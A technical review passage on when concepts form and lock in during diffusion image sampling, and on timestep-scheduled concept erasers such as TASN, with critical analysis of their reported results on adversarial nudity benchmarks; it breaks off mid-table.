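Colour's place in the early group is less certain. Görgün and colleagues describe colour as a global factor, but they ask the vision-language model only about the colour of a table. The colour palette of a whole picture may behave differently from the colour of a single object.

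Wu and colleagues could not add hats and earrings cleanly, which also seems to contradict the late position of accessories, but they wanted everything else in the image to stay the same. An insertion curve records only whether the hat is there, so an image counts as a success even if the prompt switch has also changed the wearer's face.

Görgün and colleagues measured that side effect in a separate editing experiment with 88 pairs of prompts and 20 seeds for each. They switched prompts at points where the insertion curve stood at different levels, then measured the similarity between the CLIP vectors of the edited and original images. Similarity was 0.93 for a switch at the 30% level and 0.77 at the 90% level. Between these levels, a score for how closely the change in the image followed the change in the prompt rose from 0.10 to 0.20. Switching earlier, at a higher level, therefore adds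 the concept more strongly but preserves less of the picture. The paper recommends levels between 50% and 70% and reports better results there than two existing editing methods on every measure. Its results support that claim only at 50%, because one of the existing methods preserves the original image slightly better at 60% and 70%.

The results also depend on the automated judge. Four vision-language models gave closely matching curves for six animals in SD 2.1, but this doesn't show that people would judge the images the same way. Animals are also easy to judge, since an image usually either contains a horse or doesn't. A style can be partly present, so the crossing time depends on the judge's threshold for counting a picture as a sketch.

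Abstract concepts show the same problem more clearly. For "creative" and "art", the success rate is about 80% even with the earliest switches. The fixed 50% threshold is then 62.5% of the highest rate the concept can reach, so the concept appears to lock in earlier than one that starts at 100%. If a curve never reaches 50%, it has no crossing point, and the concept is left out of the category average. Small differences between categories could therefore come from how easily the judge recognises a concept.

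### The same concept in different contexts

Category averages also hide large differences between prompts. In SDXL, a baby can be added later to a playground than to a bus stop, while the reverse is true of a teenager. Medical scrubs have to be specified earlier for a street scene than for a hospital, and a suit earlier for a hospital than for a street. Gender has to be specified earlier for a female football player or a male cashier than for more common pairings. Wild animals can be added much later to a countryside scene than to a living room. The chance of changing the style of a bowl of fruit falls to zero by about the halfway point, whereas the style of a kitchen interior can be changed for longer. The timing for age varies little between the contexts that Görgün and colleagues compared.

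They explain this by proposing that concepts unusual for their context lock in earlier. In an insertion test, this means that the window for adding the concept closes earlier, not that a horse in a living room takes shape sooner than a cat would. Training pictures of living rooms rarely include horses, so once the latent looks like an ordinary living room, the concept prompt has to counteract the model's strong bias against a horse.

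*Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) changes the prompt during sampling to avoid unwanted associations. For a daytime scene with a wolf and a bat, the method starts with "dog" and "bird" and switches to the intended animals later. The temporary prompt produces roughly the right body shapes without the night setting that the model associates with wolves and bats. The switch then only has to make small changes, such as turning the dog into a wolf, which according to the mixture theory should still be possible late in sampling.

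A concept's lock-in time can also depend on the other words in the prompt. When Görgün and colleagues added two concepts at once in SD 2.1, most concepts behaved much as they did when added alone, including a coat paired with snow. But "female" and "sketch" both stayed editable longer together than either did alone. An eraser that acts in one fixed window would therefore need some margin on either side, even if researchers knew the average lock-in time exactly.

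### Do rectified-flow models commit earlier?

Görgün and colleagues also report that rectified-flow models lock in concepts earlier and more sharply than diffusion models. A rectified-flow model trains on straight-line mixtures of image and noise:

$$x_\sigma=(1-\sigma)x_0+\sigma\epsilon$$

In SD 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the noise level σ falls from 1 to 0 during sampling, and the network predicts the velocity along the line from noise to image. SD 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-alpha are diffusion models in the narrower sense. PixArt-alpha uses a transformer, as SD 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev do, but Görgün and colleagues group its timing with the older models, so the type of network alone doesn't explain the difference in timing.

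The comparison depends on what τ means in each model. The paper's appendix defines the timestep after k of T steps as

$$t_k=1000-k\,\frac{1000}{T}$$

with T = 50 for SD 2.1 and SD 3.5 and T = 40 for SDXL. By this formula, τ is the share of steps still to come. In SD 2.1 and SDXL, that share closely tracks the noise index. In SD 3.5 it does not, because Görgün and colleagues kept each model's original sampler, and SD 3.5's sampler spends more of its steps at high noise.

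*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced Stable Diffusion 3, explains the reason for this shift. Take an image in which every pixel has the same value. At noise level σ, averaging n noisy pixels gives an estimate of that value with an error of $\sigma/((1-\sigma)\sqrt n)$. A larger image has more pixels to average, so it needs more noise to hide the same content. To keep the error constant when the number of pixels rises from n to m, the sampler has to multiply the ratio σ/(1−σ) by α = √(m/n). After comparing settings in a human preference study, the developers chose α = 3 for images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. If u is the share of steps left, the noise level is then

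$$\sigma=\frac{3u}{1+2u}$$

Halfway through the steps, σ is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

With this shift, the 50% crossing for accessories in SD 3.5 falls at σ = 0.77. At that point, the image contributes only 8% of the latent's variance, calculated as $(1-\sigma)^2/((1-\sigma)^2+\sigma^2)$. The image's share at the same crossing is 33% for SD 2.1 and 41% for SDXL, which use Stable Diffusion's older noise schedule. Measured by noise level, accessories therefore form much earlier in SD 3.5 than the step counts suggest.

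If the reported 0.53 is the sampler's actual noise level and not the share of steps left, the conclusion reverses. The image's share of the variance would be 44%, and SD 3.5 would be the latest of the three by this measure. The formula in the appendix supports the first reading. But the direction of the effect depends on the reading, so the claim about rectified flow is weaker than the claim about the order of concepts within a single model, which is the same under both readings.

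The problem is harder for FLUX.1, whose shift varies with image size. According to *TIDE* (2026), its shift parameter rises from 0.5 for an image divided into 256 patches to 1.15 for one with 4,096. After the same share of steps, a large image is therefore noisier than a small one.

Newer measurements support the view that large rectified-flow models settle at least the composition of an image early in sampling. Duan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Picture?*, followed the model's running estimate of the clean image in FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and SD3.5-Large. They split each estimate into five frequency bands, from coarse to fine, and measured how closely each band matched the final image. To separate the effect of the starting noise from that of the prompt, they first subtracted the average over seeds for the same prompt. In FLUX.1-dev, the four coarser bands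 reached an agreement of 0.5 while σ was above 0.9, and the finest reached it only after σ fell below 0.87. A woman's pose and hat were already visible at σ of about 0.97. With SD 3.5's shift, σ stays above 0.9 for the first quarter of the sampling steps.

These measurements don't establish that rectified flow is the cause, because Duan and colleagues didn't include an older diffusion model for comparison. The models in the insertion study also differ in their training data, text encoders and default guidance, any of which could change crossing times.

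### Removing a concept instead of adding it

Erasure resembles deletion more than insertion, since an erasure method usually has to handle a prompt that asks for the target concept. Görgün and colleagues also tested deletion. They start with the concept prompt, switch to the base prompt at a chosen step, and check whether the concept is still in the finished image. They call the score "concept deletion success", but it is the share of images that still contain the concept, so a low score means successful removal.

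In the curves for example prompts in SD 2.1 and SDXL, deletion tends to fail considerably earlier in sampling than insertion does. So for part of the run, changing the prompt can still add a concept that it could no longer remove. The timing varies between concepts and prompts, so no single threshold fits them all.

They offer two explanations. Starting with the concept prompt primes the latent for the concept from the first step, which makes later removal harder. The kind of change also matters, because switching between opposites, such as night and morning, behaves differently from leaving a concept out. They therefore consider deletion scores less stable and harder to compare across concepts and models, and base their main results on insertion alone.

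Part of the asymmetry has a simple statistical explanation. The base prompt, "a photo of a person", is compatible with glasses, so it does little to remove them once they have started to form in the latent. The prompt "a photo of a person with glasses" rules out a bare face, so it keeps pushing the latent toward glasses.

The Gaussian clusters from the theory of critical windows can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose the "glasses" and "no glasses" clusters lie 5 standard deviations apart in the clean data, and the base prompt produces glasses 10% of the time and the concept prompt 99% of the time. If noising has reduced the distance between the clusters to g standard deviations, being at the centre of one cluster multiplies the odds that a latent will end up in that cluster by $e^{g^2/2}$. Deletion becomes less likely than not when this factor exceeds the base prompt's odds of 9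 to 1 against glasses, which happens at g = 2.1. Insertion becomes less likely than not when the factor exceeds the concept prompt's odds of 99 to 1 in favour of glasses, at g = 3.0. On Stable Diffusion's 50-step schedule, these points come after about 21 and 28 steps. The calculation ignores guidance, and the percentages are only examples, but it shows that deletion can fail earlier than insertion even when adding and removing glasses cover the same distance.

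It also suggests how the deletion test differs from a real eraser. Switching to a neutral prompt only stops prompting for the concept, whereas Erased Stable Diffusion and Safe Latent Diffusion push the prediction away from it, much like raising the odds against the concept far above 9 to 1. Such a method might still remove the concept at a step where a neutral prompt no longer can. The deletion curves are therefore best read as a guide to erasers that only replace the prompt's meaning with something neutral. A concept that is very common in its context, such as mountains in a landscape, is even harder to remove this way because the neutral prompt may bring it back.

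### Lock-in is not the moment of formation

A failed insertion shows that the prompt changed too late to add the concept, but not when the concept would have formed if it had been in the prompt from the start. For example, SD 2.1 can still add an accessory half of the time when the prompt changes after 27 of 50 steps, but glasses included from the start may have formed long before then.

Recent measurements suggest that the gap can be large. *CAST* (2026) decodes the model's estimate of the clean image at every step and measures how well it matches the prompt, again with CLIP. The match rises steeply, then levels off after about 11% of denoising in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. (*CAST* also calls its time variable τ, but counts it upwards from the initial noise.) By that point the estimates already show the main layout. In the insertion study, adding an accessory to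 the prompt after 47% of the steps still worked half of the time in SD 3.5. These results are compatible because a match with the whole prompt is a poor measure of small details, and parts of an early layout can still change.

The starting noise also settles some of an image's content before the prompt has had much time to affect it. Duan and colleagues split this noise into a coarse part, the averages over two-by-two blocks of cells, and a fine remainder. When they replaced only the fine part, the early estimates kept most of what was specific to the original seed, with a cosine similarity between 0.86 and 0.98, but when they replaced the coarse part, the similarity fell to nearly zero. A seed may therefore favour a certain composition, and so certain concepts, from step 0, and an insertion curve averages over these differences between seeds.

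Guidance strength complicates both questions. A higher weight should help a late prompt take effect, but it also applies before the switch, when it pulls the latent more strongly toward the base prompt. Görgün and colleagues used only each model's default weight, so their crossing times hold for those defaults, and the net effect of stronger guidance remains untested. Duan and colleagues found that withholding guidance at the start changes the final image, which suggests that guidance has an appreciable effect in the first phase.

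The difference between formation and lock-in matters when choosing when to start an eraser. If the eraser starts at the 50% insertion crossing because the model can still be steered at that point, the target might already be well established in the latent.

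## Measuring concept signals inside the network and suppressing them one window at a time

To find out when a network starts to build a concept, researchers record its internal activity while it generates an image. They also block part of that activity for a few steps and check whether the concept still appears. Much of this work focuses on cross-attention, because the prompt enters the network there.

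### When cross-attention stops changing

*Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the cross-attention outputs of Stable Diffusion 2.1 changed from one step to the next in 25-step runs on 1,000 COCO captions. The change shrank towards zero within 5 to 10 steps. The aim was to speed up sampling by storing outputs that no longer change instead of recomputing them.

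An output can stop changing and still matter, because the same signal may keep pushing the latent at every later step. Liu and colleagues therefore also blanked out the prompt for part of the run and measured FID, where lower is better:

| Prompt present during | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 steps | 23.9 | 22.6 | 24.6 |
| First 10 steps only | 23.0 | 21.8 | 23.2 |
| Last 15 steps only | 37.3 | 53.3 | 108.7 |

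In SD 2.1, supplying the prompt for just the first five steps was enough, with an FID of 20.9, but three steps were not (29.3). Withholding the prompt for the first quarter of a 100-step run raised FID only from 22.2 to 26.4. Withholding it for the first 40% of a 50-step run raised FID to 48.4.

The test's blank prompt removes guidance as well as cross-attention's contribution, because the two predictions in the guidance formula become identical. FID also doesn't measure whether each image matches its prompt. When Liu and colleagues stored the cross-attention outputs after ten steps and reused them for the rest of the run, the match got slightly worse. SDXL's CLIP score fell from 34.1 to 33.4, and SD 2.1's score for rendering the requested textures fell from 47.2 to 45.3. Late cross-attention therefore still adds a little content. That amount may be negligible when the goal is faster sampling,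 but an eraser fails if a single recognisable detail remains.

Averages over all layers and captions can also hide changes in where the network attends. *D-Fusion* (2025) describes attention maps that are vague at first, mark each item's position midway through sampling, and later move to details such as a cat's face. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that in FLUX, a newer transformer model, a word's map quickly contracts to a compact, stable area, and that maps that stay scattered tend to precede missing or distorted objects. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that layout and the outlines of large objects stabilise in the internal features of Stable Diffusion 2 after 20 to 30% of sampling, with a similar pattern in SD 3.5. The three papers agree that an object's position settles early but differ on whether attention then stays there, and none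 measures when a style or a face is complete.

### What sparse autoencoders find at different steps

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. These directions are called features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as grass or a building.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the start, middle and end of a 50-step run. They labelled each feature with the objects that usually appeared where it was active. They then used the active features to predict where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished image. At the first step, the predicted and actual areas overlapped by 0.26 on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), although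 the model's estimate of the image still showed nothing recognisable. Accuracy levelled off by the middle of the run.

An overlap of 0.26 is only a rough match, and guessing that every object is in the centre would also score above zero. But the predictions also worked, though less accurately, with features from the network's unprompted pass. At the first step that pass receives only noise, so any information in its features about a particular image's layout must come from the starting noise. This agrees with Duan and colleagues' finding that the coarse part of the noise biases the image toward a certain composition.

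Tinaz and colleagues then changed the features to see how the generated images would change. In one experiment they tried to confine an object to a chosen quarter of the image, where it would land 25% of the time by chance. In another they strengthened a feature for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting, and counted an edit as successful if the image's CLIP similarity to that concept rose at all.

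| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit successful | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% of sampling | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

LPIPS measures how different two images look, so a low value means the edit changed little of the picture. (The paper's text swaps the early and final success rates for style, but its results for individual features support the order shown here.) Edits could move objects early in sampling but not later. Style edits worked best in the middle, while early ones mostly rearranged the scene.

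However, the stages differ in more than timing. The early object edits used ten times the strength of the middle ones, and the final stage covers half as many steps as either of the others. The test for a successful style edit is also easy to pass. A random change would raise the similarity about half the time, so the small gains at the start and end are weak evidence that style could be changed then. The "cartoon" features at the three stages may also differ in meaning, because Tinaz and colleagues matched them across separate dictionaries by the similarity of their labels.

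*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) avoided this matching problem by training one dictionary for all 50 steps of SDXL and four blocks of its U-Net, a network that shrinks the image grid and then enlarges it. In the earliest of these blocks, the overlap between a concept's five strongest features and its five strongest at the start fell from 0.75 to 0.49 during sampling. Activity also shifted towards the later blocks. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, features in the shrinking half weakened while others in the enlarging half strengthened. An eraser that always suppresses the same few features in one block would therefore miss more of the concept's signal as sampling proceeds.

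Lei and Yao's own eraser subtracts the selected features at every step and in all four blocks. On 142 nudity prompts, it reduced the images NudeNet flagged from 59 to 1, and the remaining one showed a bare foot. It worked less well on styles. Raising the number of suppressed features from 10 to 50 per block weakened Van Gogh, cyberpunk and three other styles but didn't fully remove them. Lei and Yao attribute this to the difficulty of finding the right features, because a style spreads over colour, light and texture across the whole picture. Erased objects also left traces. When a horse was erased, its replacement often kept the horse's outline, and removing a green truck left green in the background.

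A dictionary can also give the wrong timing for a feature, because most of what a layer contains at one step comes from earlier steps. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 every ten steps and found that a linear formula could predict two thirds of the variance in each recording from the previous one. They then trained an autoencoder on the unpredicted part. Of its features, 21% peaked in the last 40% of sampling, compared with 3% for an autoencoder trained on the raw activations.

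To test these dates, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at one of four known steps and tried to identify that step from the five features that changed most. They were right 60% of the time, but with the ordinary autoencoder they did no better than chance (25%). The network therefore represents new content late in sampling. But a count of features doesn't show how much of the image they control, and the researchers didn't sort the features into objects, styles and other concepts.

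### The heads that serve a concept stay the same

Each cross-attention layer has several heads that compute attention in parallel, and Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 in total. In *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how relevant each head is to 34 kinds of concept, such as animals, colours and materials. At every step of generating 2,100 images, they found the concept whose words best matched each head's queries and added a point to that head's score for the concept. Each concept therefore has 128 scores, which show which heads matter most for it. When they weakened the heads for "material" starting with the most relevant, a copper object lost its copper look after 11 heads, whereas in the reverse order the copper was still visible after 71.

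They also made a separate list for each of the 50 steps. The 1,700 lists clustered by concept and not by step, and the averages for different steps were almost identical. This is compatible with the changing features that Lei and Yao found, because one head can carry many features. The scores rank the heads but leave out the size of their output, so they don't show whether a concept is equally active throughout. An eraser could therefore target the same heads at every step, but it needs another measurement to decide how strongly to suppress them.

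### Concept energy

Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, supply such a measurement. They build on spectral nullification, an eraser from Bae and colleagues that suppresses parts of the cross-attention heads without any training. Each head h multiplies the word vectors by a fixed matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into components:

$$W^{(h)}=\sum_i\sigma_i^{(h)}\,\mathbf{u}_i^{(h)}\big(\mathbf{v}_i^{(h)}\big)^{T}$$

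A component measures how far a word vector points along $\mathbf{u}_i$, multiplies the result by $\sigma_i$, and writes it into the image features along $\mathbf{v}_i$. Spectral nullification ranks the components by how strongly they respond to the difference between a prompt with the target concept and one without it. It then switches off the top 20% at every step.

To find out when these components are active, Bandara and colleagues compare a base prompt $p_b$, such as "A photo of a woman", with a concept prompt $p_c$, "A photo of a nude woman". Let $\Delta\mathbf{x}_k(p)$ be what cross-attention adds to the image features at sampling step k. They average the difference between the two prompts over all N positions in the image and measure how much of it lies along each component's output direction:

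$$\delta_i^{(h)}(k)=\left|\left\langle\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\Delta\mathbf{x}_k(p_c)-\Delta\mathbf{x}_k(p_b)\big]_n,\ \mathbf{v}_i^{(h)}\right\rangle\right|$$

The concept energy combines all components, after averaging each one over six pairs of prompts:

$$E_c(k)=\sqrt{\sum_{h,i}\bar\delta_i^{(h)}(k)^2}$$

Energy is the size of the change that the concept's words make to the cross-attention output at one step. A running total gives the step by which half the energy for the whole run has accumulated.

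They measured 36 concepts, 12 in each of three categories. The first, which they call content, covers mostly unsafe material, including nudity, gore, weapons, drug use, hate symbols and fire. The objects include churches, cars, dogs and pizza, and the styles include Van Gogh, Picasso, anime and pixel art. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30 steps, and again on SDXL, the averages and their standard errors were:

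| Category | Half of energy, SD 1.4 | 90% of energy, SD 1.4 | Half of energy, SDXL | 90% of energy, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | step 4.2 ± 0.8 | 13.6 ± 1.2 | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 14.9 ± 1.3 |
| Objects | step 6.3 ± 0.9 | 18.1 ± 1.4 | 7.2 ± 1.0 | 19.6 ± 1.1 |
| Styles | step 8.7 ± 1.1 | 22.4 ± 1.7 | 9.9 ± 0.9 | 23.2 ± 1.6 |

In SD 1.4, the half-energy points fall near timesteps 860, 790 and 710. The gap between unsafe content and styles is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Neighbouring categories are less clearly separated, with gaps of under two standard errors. The paper also reports the average position of the energy, which separates neighbouring categories better, at about 2.4 standard errors. Individual concepts typically differ from their category's average by three or four steps, so a concept's category is a poor guide to its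 timing. The categories are also not purely visual, since a weapon or a fire could equally count as an object.

Finding the same order in SDXL makes it more credible, but both models are U-Nets, and Bandara and colleagues didn't test a rectified-flow transformer. Their order also conflicts with the insertion experiments, in which styles become fixed first. However, those experiments test how late a prompt can introduce a concept, whereas energy measures how long the prompt keeps adding to one that was there from the start.

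A concept can persist in the image even as its energy falls. Once the latent contains a naked body, the network can keep refining it from the latent, with little input from the prompt. An eraser that acts only on cross-attention can't remove the part that comes from the latent.

Cross-attention might also fade for every prompt. To rule this out, Bandara and colleagues scored how well a word such as "nude" aligns with the active components, subtracted the score for unrelated words such as "algorithm", and found that the difference also declines. But the difference would normally decline even if cross-attention faded for every prompt, because each word's alignment with each component is fixed and both scores therefore weight the same component activity by different constants. The different rates of decay across categories are better evidence that the concept matters.

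### Suppressing nudity in one window at a time

Energy only correlates with what appears in the image, so Bandara and colleagues also applied spectral nullification in one window of steps at a time. They used P4D, a set of adversarial prompts that elicit nudity, and counted the images that NudeNet flagged. Below, each window's share of the full reduction is its drop in attack success divided by 51.22 points, the drop when suppression is applied at every step.

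| Steps suppressed, of 30 | Attack success | Share of full reduction | Share of concept energy | CLIP score on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.76% | – | – | 31.54 |
| 0–5 | 37.85% | 62% | 43% | 31.47 |
| 5–10 | 57.64% | 24% | 23% | 31.41 |
| 10–20 | 63.18% | 13% | 22% | 31.24 |
| 20–30 | 67.43% | 5% | 12% | 31.12 |
| All | 18.54% | 100% | 100% | 30.64 |

Suppression in the first sixth of the run accounts for more than three fifths of the reduction in attack success. It lowers attack success by 6.4 percentage points per step, compared with 0.2 in the last third. The effects of suppressing each of the four windows add up to slightly more than the effect of suppressing every step, so they seem to be almost independent.

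Early suppression alone still erases concepts poorly. It leaves an attack success rate of 37.85%, twice the rate under full suppression and more than half of the original rate. The components it blocks become active again after the fifth step, with more than half of the prompt's energy still to come. If the effects are additive, suppressing the first ten steps would leave a rate of about 26%, but Bandara and colleagues didn't test this combination.

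The last window's effect may be noise. The published rates for the unedited model and most older erasers match whole numbers of images out of 205, which suggests that P4D contains 205 prompts here. A rate near 70% would then have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and suppression in the last window lowers it by only 2.33 points. The first window's effect is much larger than that margin.

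Nudity is also atypical of unsafe content. If the table's energy shares are for nudity, half of its energy has passed by about step 6 and 90% only after step 20, compared with averages of 4.2 and 13.6 steps for unsafe content. Its timing is then closer to an object's, with a tail almost as long as a style's.

The test covers only nudity, so it doesn't show that late suppression is useless for styles. On average, half of a style's energy comes after step 8.7, and Tinaz and colleagues found that style edits worked best in the middle of sampling. Suppressing Van Gogh or watercolour in the same four windows would settle the question, but Bandara and colleagues suppressed styles only throughout the run.

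### A schedule that follows the energy

Suppression costs quality because the blocked components also carry information unrelated to the target. Bandara and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem. Let r(k) be the strength of suppression at step k, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Within the blocked components, let $c_k$ be the size of the signal that belongs to the concept and $g_k$ the size of the rest. They minimise the damage while requiring a total amount of removal R:

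$$\min_r\ \sum_k r(k)^2g_k^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_k r(k)\,c_k\ge R$$

Introducing a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to r(k) to zero gives

$$2\,r(k)\,g_k^2=\lambda c_k\quad\Rightarrow\quad r(k)=\frac{\lambda c_k}{2g_k^2}$$

If $g_k$ is the same at every step, the best strength is proportional to $c_k$, and the constraint makes it $r(k)=R\,c_k/\sum_j c_j^2$. A uniform schedule that removes the same total does (1 + CV²) times as much damage, where CV is the standard deviation of $c_k$ over the run divided by its mean. Bandara and colleagues use the concept energy in place of $c_k$, and its CV is 71% for unsafe content and 64% for styles. In theory, their schedule therefore does about 34% less damage than a uniform one for unsafe content and 29% less for styles.

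The result assumes stable interference, meaning that $g_k$ barely changes during sampling. Bandara and colleagues measured $g_k^2$ and found an average coefficient of variation of 9.4%, compared with 67.1% for the energy, so by this measure the assumption holds well.

The window test is less favourable. Suppressing one step lowers the CLIP score on ordinary captions by 0.014 in the first window and 0.042 in the last, so the actual damage per step triples even if $g_k$ stays constant. Blocking 1% of the total energy also has less effect later, lowering attack success by 0.74 percentage points in the first window but only 0.19 in the last. Both trends suggest that, for nudity, the best schedule would be even more concentrated in the early steps than the energy is. But the CLIP differences are small, and the paper doesn't give their margins of error.

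Their eraser, timestep-adaptive spectral nullification (TASN), multiplies the selected components at step k by

$$\alpha(k)=1-(1-\alpha_{\min})\left(\frac{E_c(k)}{\max_j E_c(j)}\right)^{\gamma}$$

With the default settings, $\alpha_{\min}=0$ and $\gamma=1$, TASN blocks the components completely at the step with the most energy and by half when the energy is half its peak. At each step, it also narrows the fixed 20% to the components whose activity is at least a tenth of the most active one's.

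This second mechanism undercuts the derivation. By the paper's definitions, the components that remain carry only the concept, so suppressing them should do no damage and there would be no reason to hold back at any step. In practice, suppressing them fully throughout the run does lower the CLIP score, as these results on P4D show:

| Method | Suppression budget | Attack success | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
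| Uniform, top 20% of components | 49,140 | 18.54% | 30.64 |
| Uniform, top 8% of components | 19,650 | 43.27% | 31.16 |
| Scheduled strength, fixed components | – | 12.76% | 31.25 |
| Full strength, components chosen per step | – | 11.71% | 31.19 |
| TASN (both) | 19,068 | 10.93% | 31.37 |

The budget is the number of suppressed components summed over all steps, weighted by strength. At nearly the same budget, attack success is 10.93% with TASN and 43.27% with the uniform method, which Bandara and colleagues take as proof that timing explains the gain. But the uniform method met the budget by dropping more than half of its components at every step, including the first five, while TASN can still suppress the full 20% when those components are active. The comparison therefore changes both the timing and the number of components suppressed at each step. Running TASN's schedule backwards would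 be a cleaner test. Choosing components at each step accounts for most of the gain by itself, and the strength schedule lowers attack success by only another 0.78 points.

It is more puzzling that TASN removes more nudity than the uniform method, even though it never suppresses any component more strongly. The theory predicts only less damage for the same amount of removal, so it doesn't explain this result. Blocking components that are barely active may push the latent in directions that bring some nudity back, but the paper doesn't test this or any other explanation.

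The exponent γ changes how sharply suppression concentrates on the peak. With γ = 2, attack success is 11.14% and the CLIP score is 31.42. With γ = 0.5, they are 9.88% and 31.07. The lower γ spreads suppression more evenly, which removes a little more nudity but reduces quality somewhat.

### How the schedule compares with other erasers

Bandara and colleagues compared TASN with other erasers on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives attack success rates for nudity, in percent. Ring-A-Bell, shown in three settings, and MMA are sets of adversarial prompts. RECE is a closed-form edit like Unified Concept Editing, and SAFREE steers sampling without training. ANT and SDErasure are fine-tuning methods that treat some timesteps differently from others.

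| Eraser | Ring-A-Bell K16 | K38 | K77 | I2P | MMA | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9 | 94.7 | 87.4 | 25.0 | 68.1 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 76.8 | 79.0 | 74.7 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 50.2 | 26.1 |
| Ablating Concepts | 88.4 | 88.4 | 84.2 | 19.3 | 58.5 | 63.4 | 44.4 |
| ANT | 62.7 | 70.2 | 61.4 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 32.5 | 16.0 |
| SDErasure | 66.2 | 68.0 | 77.3 | 7.5 | 16.8 | 17.7 | 13.9 |
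| Unified Concept Editing | 22.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 8.1 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 21.1 |
| RECE | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 25.0 | 21.5 | 9.2 |
| SAFREE | 65.3 | 55.8 | 45.3 | 6.3 | 29.9 | 38.5 | 14.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 68.4 | 60.0 | 50.5 | 8.4 | 48.7 | 43.9 | 23.9 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 19.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 7.0 |
| Spectral nullification | 41.1 | 35.8 | 30.5 | 4.2 | 17.6 | 18.5 | 8.5 |
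| TASN | 30.2 | 10.1 | 21.0 | 2.3 | 12.2 | 10.9 | 6.9 |

TASN beats uniform spectral nullification in every column. It also beats all the other erasers on I2P, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, but by a much smaller margin, with the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion less than one percentage point behind on each. That setting beats TASN on MMA and two of the three Ring-A-Bell tests, and RECE beats TASN on all three Ring-A-Bell tests. TASN's main advantage is that it gives better results on ordinary prompts with similar removal. Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting, spectral nullification and RECE have the lowest CLIP scores in the comparison.

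The rows may not be fully comparable. On P4D, the figures for TASN, ANT and SDErasure don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 205, unlike those for the other erasers, so they probably come from a different procedure, such as averaging several runs. The difference between 10.93% and 11.71% is fewer than two prompts, too few to rank the two methods. The results also don't show how well TASN would resist an attacker who knows its schedule and searches for prompts that exploit the weakly suppressed steps.

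Bandara and colleagues also ran TASN on all 36 concepts, with 20 prompts for each, and used CLIP to evaluate the results. TASN left 25.6% of unsafe content, 36.7% of objects and 41.2% of styles, compared with 38.5%, 45.2% and 54.8% for uniform suppression. Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting did slightly better on objects, at 33.4%. Styles were the hardest to remove under all three methods. Uniform suppression blocks the same share of components at every step, so the longer-lasting energy of styles can't be the whole reason. Lei and Yao had difficulty finding a compact set of features for a style, which suggests that what is suppressed matters as well as when.

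## Guidance and safety checks that act during only part of sampling

An eraser that suppresses parts of cross-attention needs access to the network's layers. Guidance needs access only to the sampler. If the prompt c has a weight s(t) and an unwanted concept $c_-$ has a weight λ(t), the guidance formula becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s(t)\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]-\lambda(t)\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_-)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)]$$

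The last term pushes the latent away from the unwanted concept. Many image generators offer negative prompts, a version that takes less compute and replaces the empty prompt in the ordinary formula with $c_-$. One weight then sets both the pull towards $c$ and the push away from $c_-$.

If λ(t) is zero for the first steps, the latent follows its usual path until the push starts. This preserves the composition, but the target may already be part of that composition. If λ(t) is zero for the last steps, the latent keeps the earlier changes, but nothing counteracts the original prompt during those steps.

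The earlier Gaussian example of glasses shows that stopping the push early is riskier when the prompt asks for the target. Suppose the push has moved a latent to the centre of the "no glasses" cluster. When the prompt asks for glasses, they will probably come back if the push ends before about step 28 of 50. When the prompt doesn't mention glasses, the face will probably stay without glasses no matter when the push ends.

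### Ordinary guidance helps most in the middle

Users of Stable Diffusion were already suggesting weights that change during sampling in 2022. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, measured how much this can improve images. They amplify the prompt only within an interval of noise levels:

$$w(\sigma)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if }\sigma_{\text{lo}}<\sigma\le\sigma_{\text{hi}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

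Here σ is the ratio of noise to signal, $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which starts at 14.6 in Stable Diffusion. The prompt still affects sampling outside the interval, but guidance does not amplify its effect.

They searched for the best weight and interval on three models that generate ImageNet pictures from class labels:

| Model | FID, guidance throughout | FID, limited interval | Best interval of σ | Guided steps |
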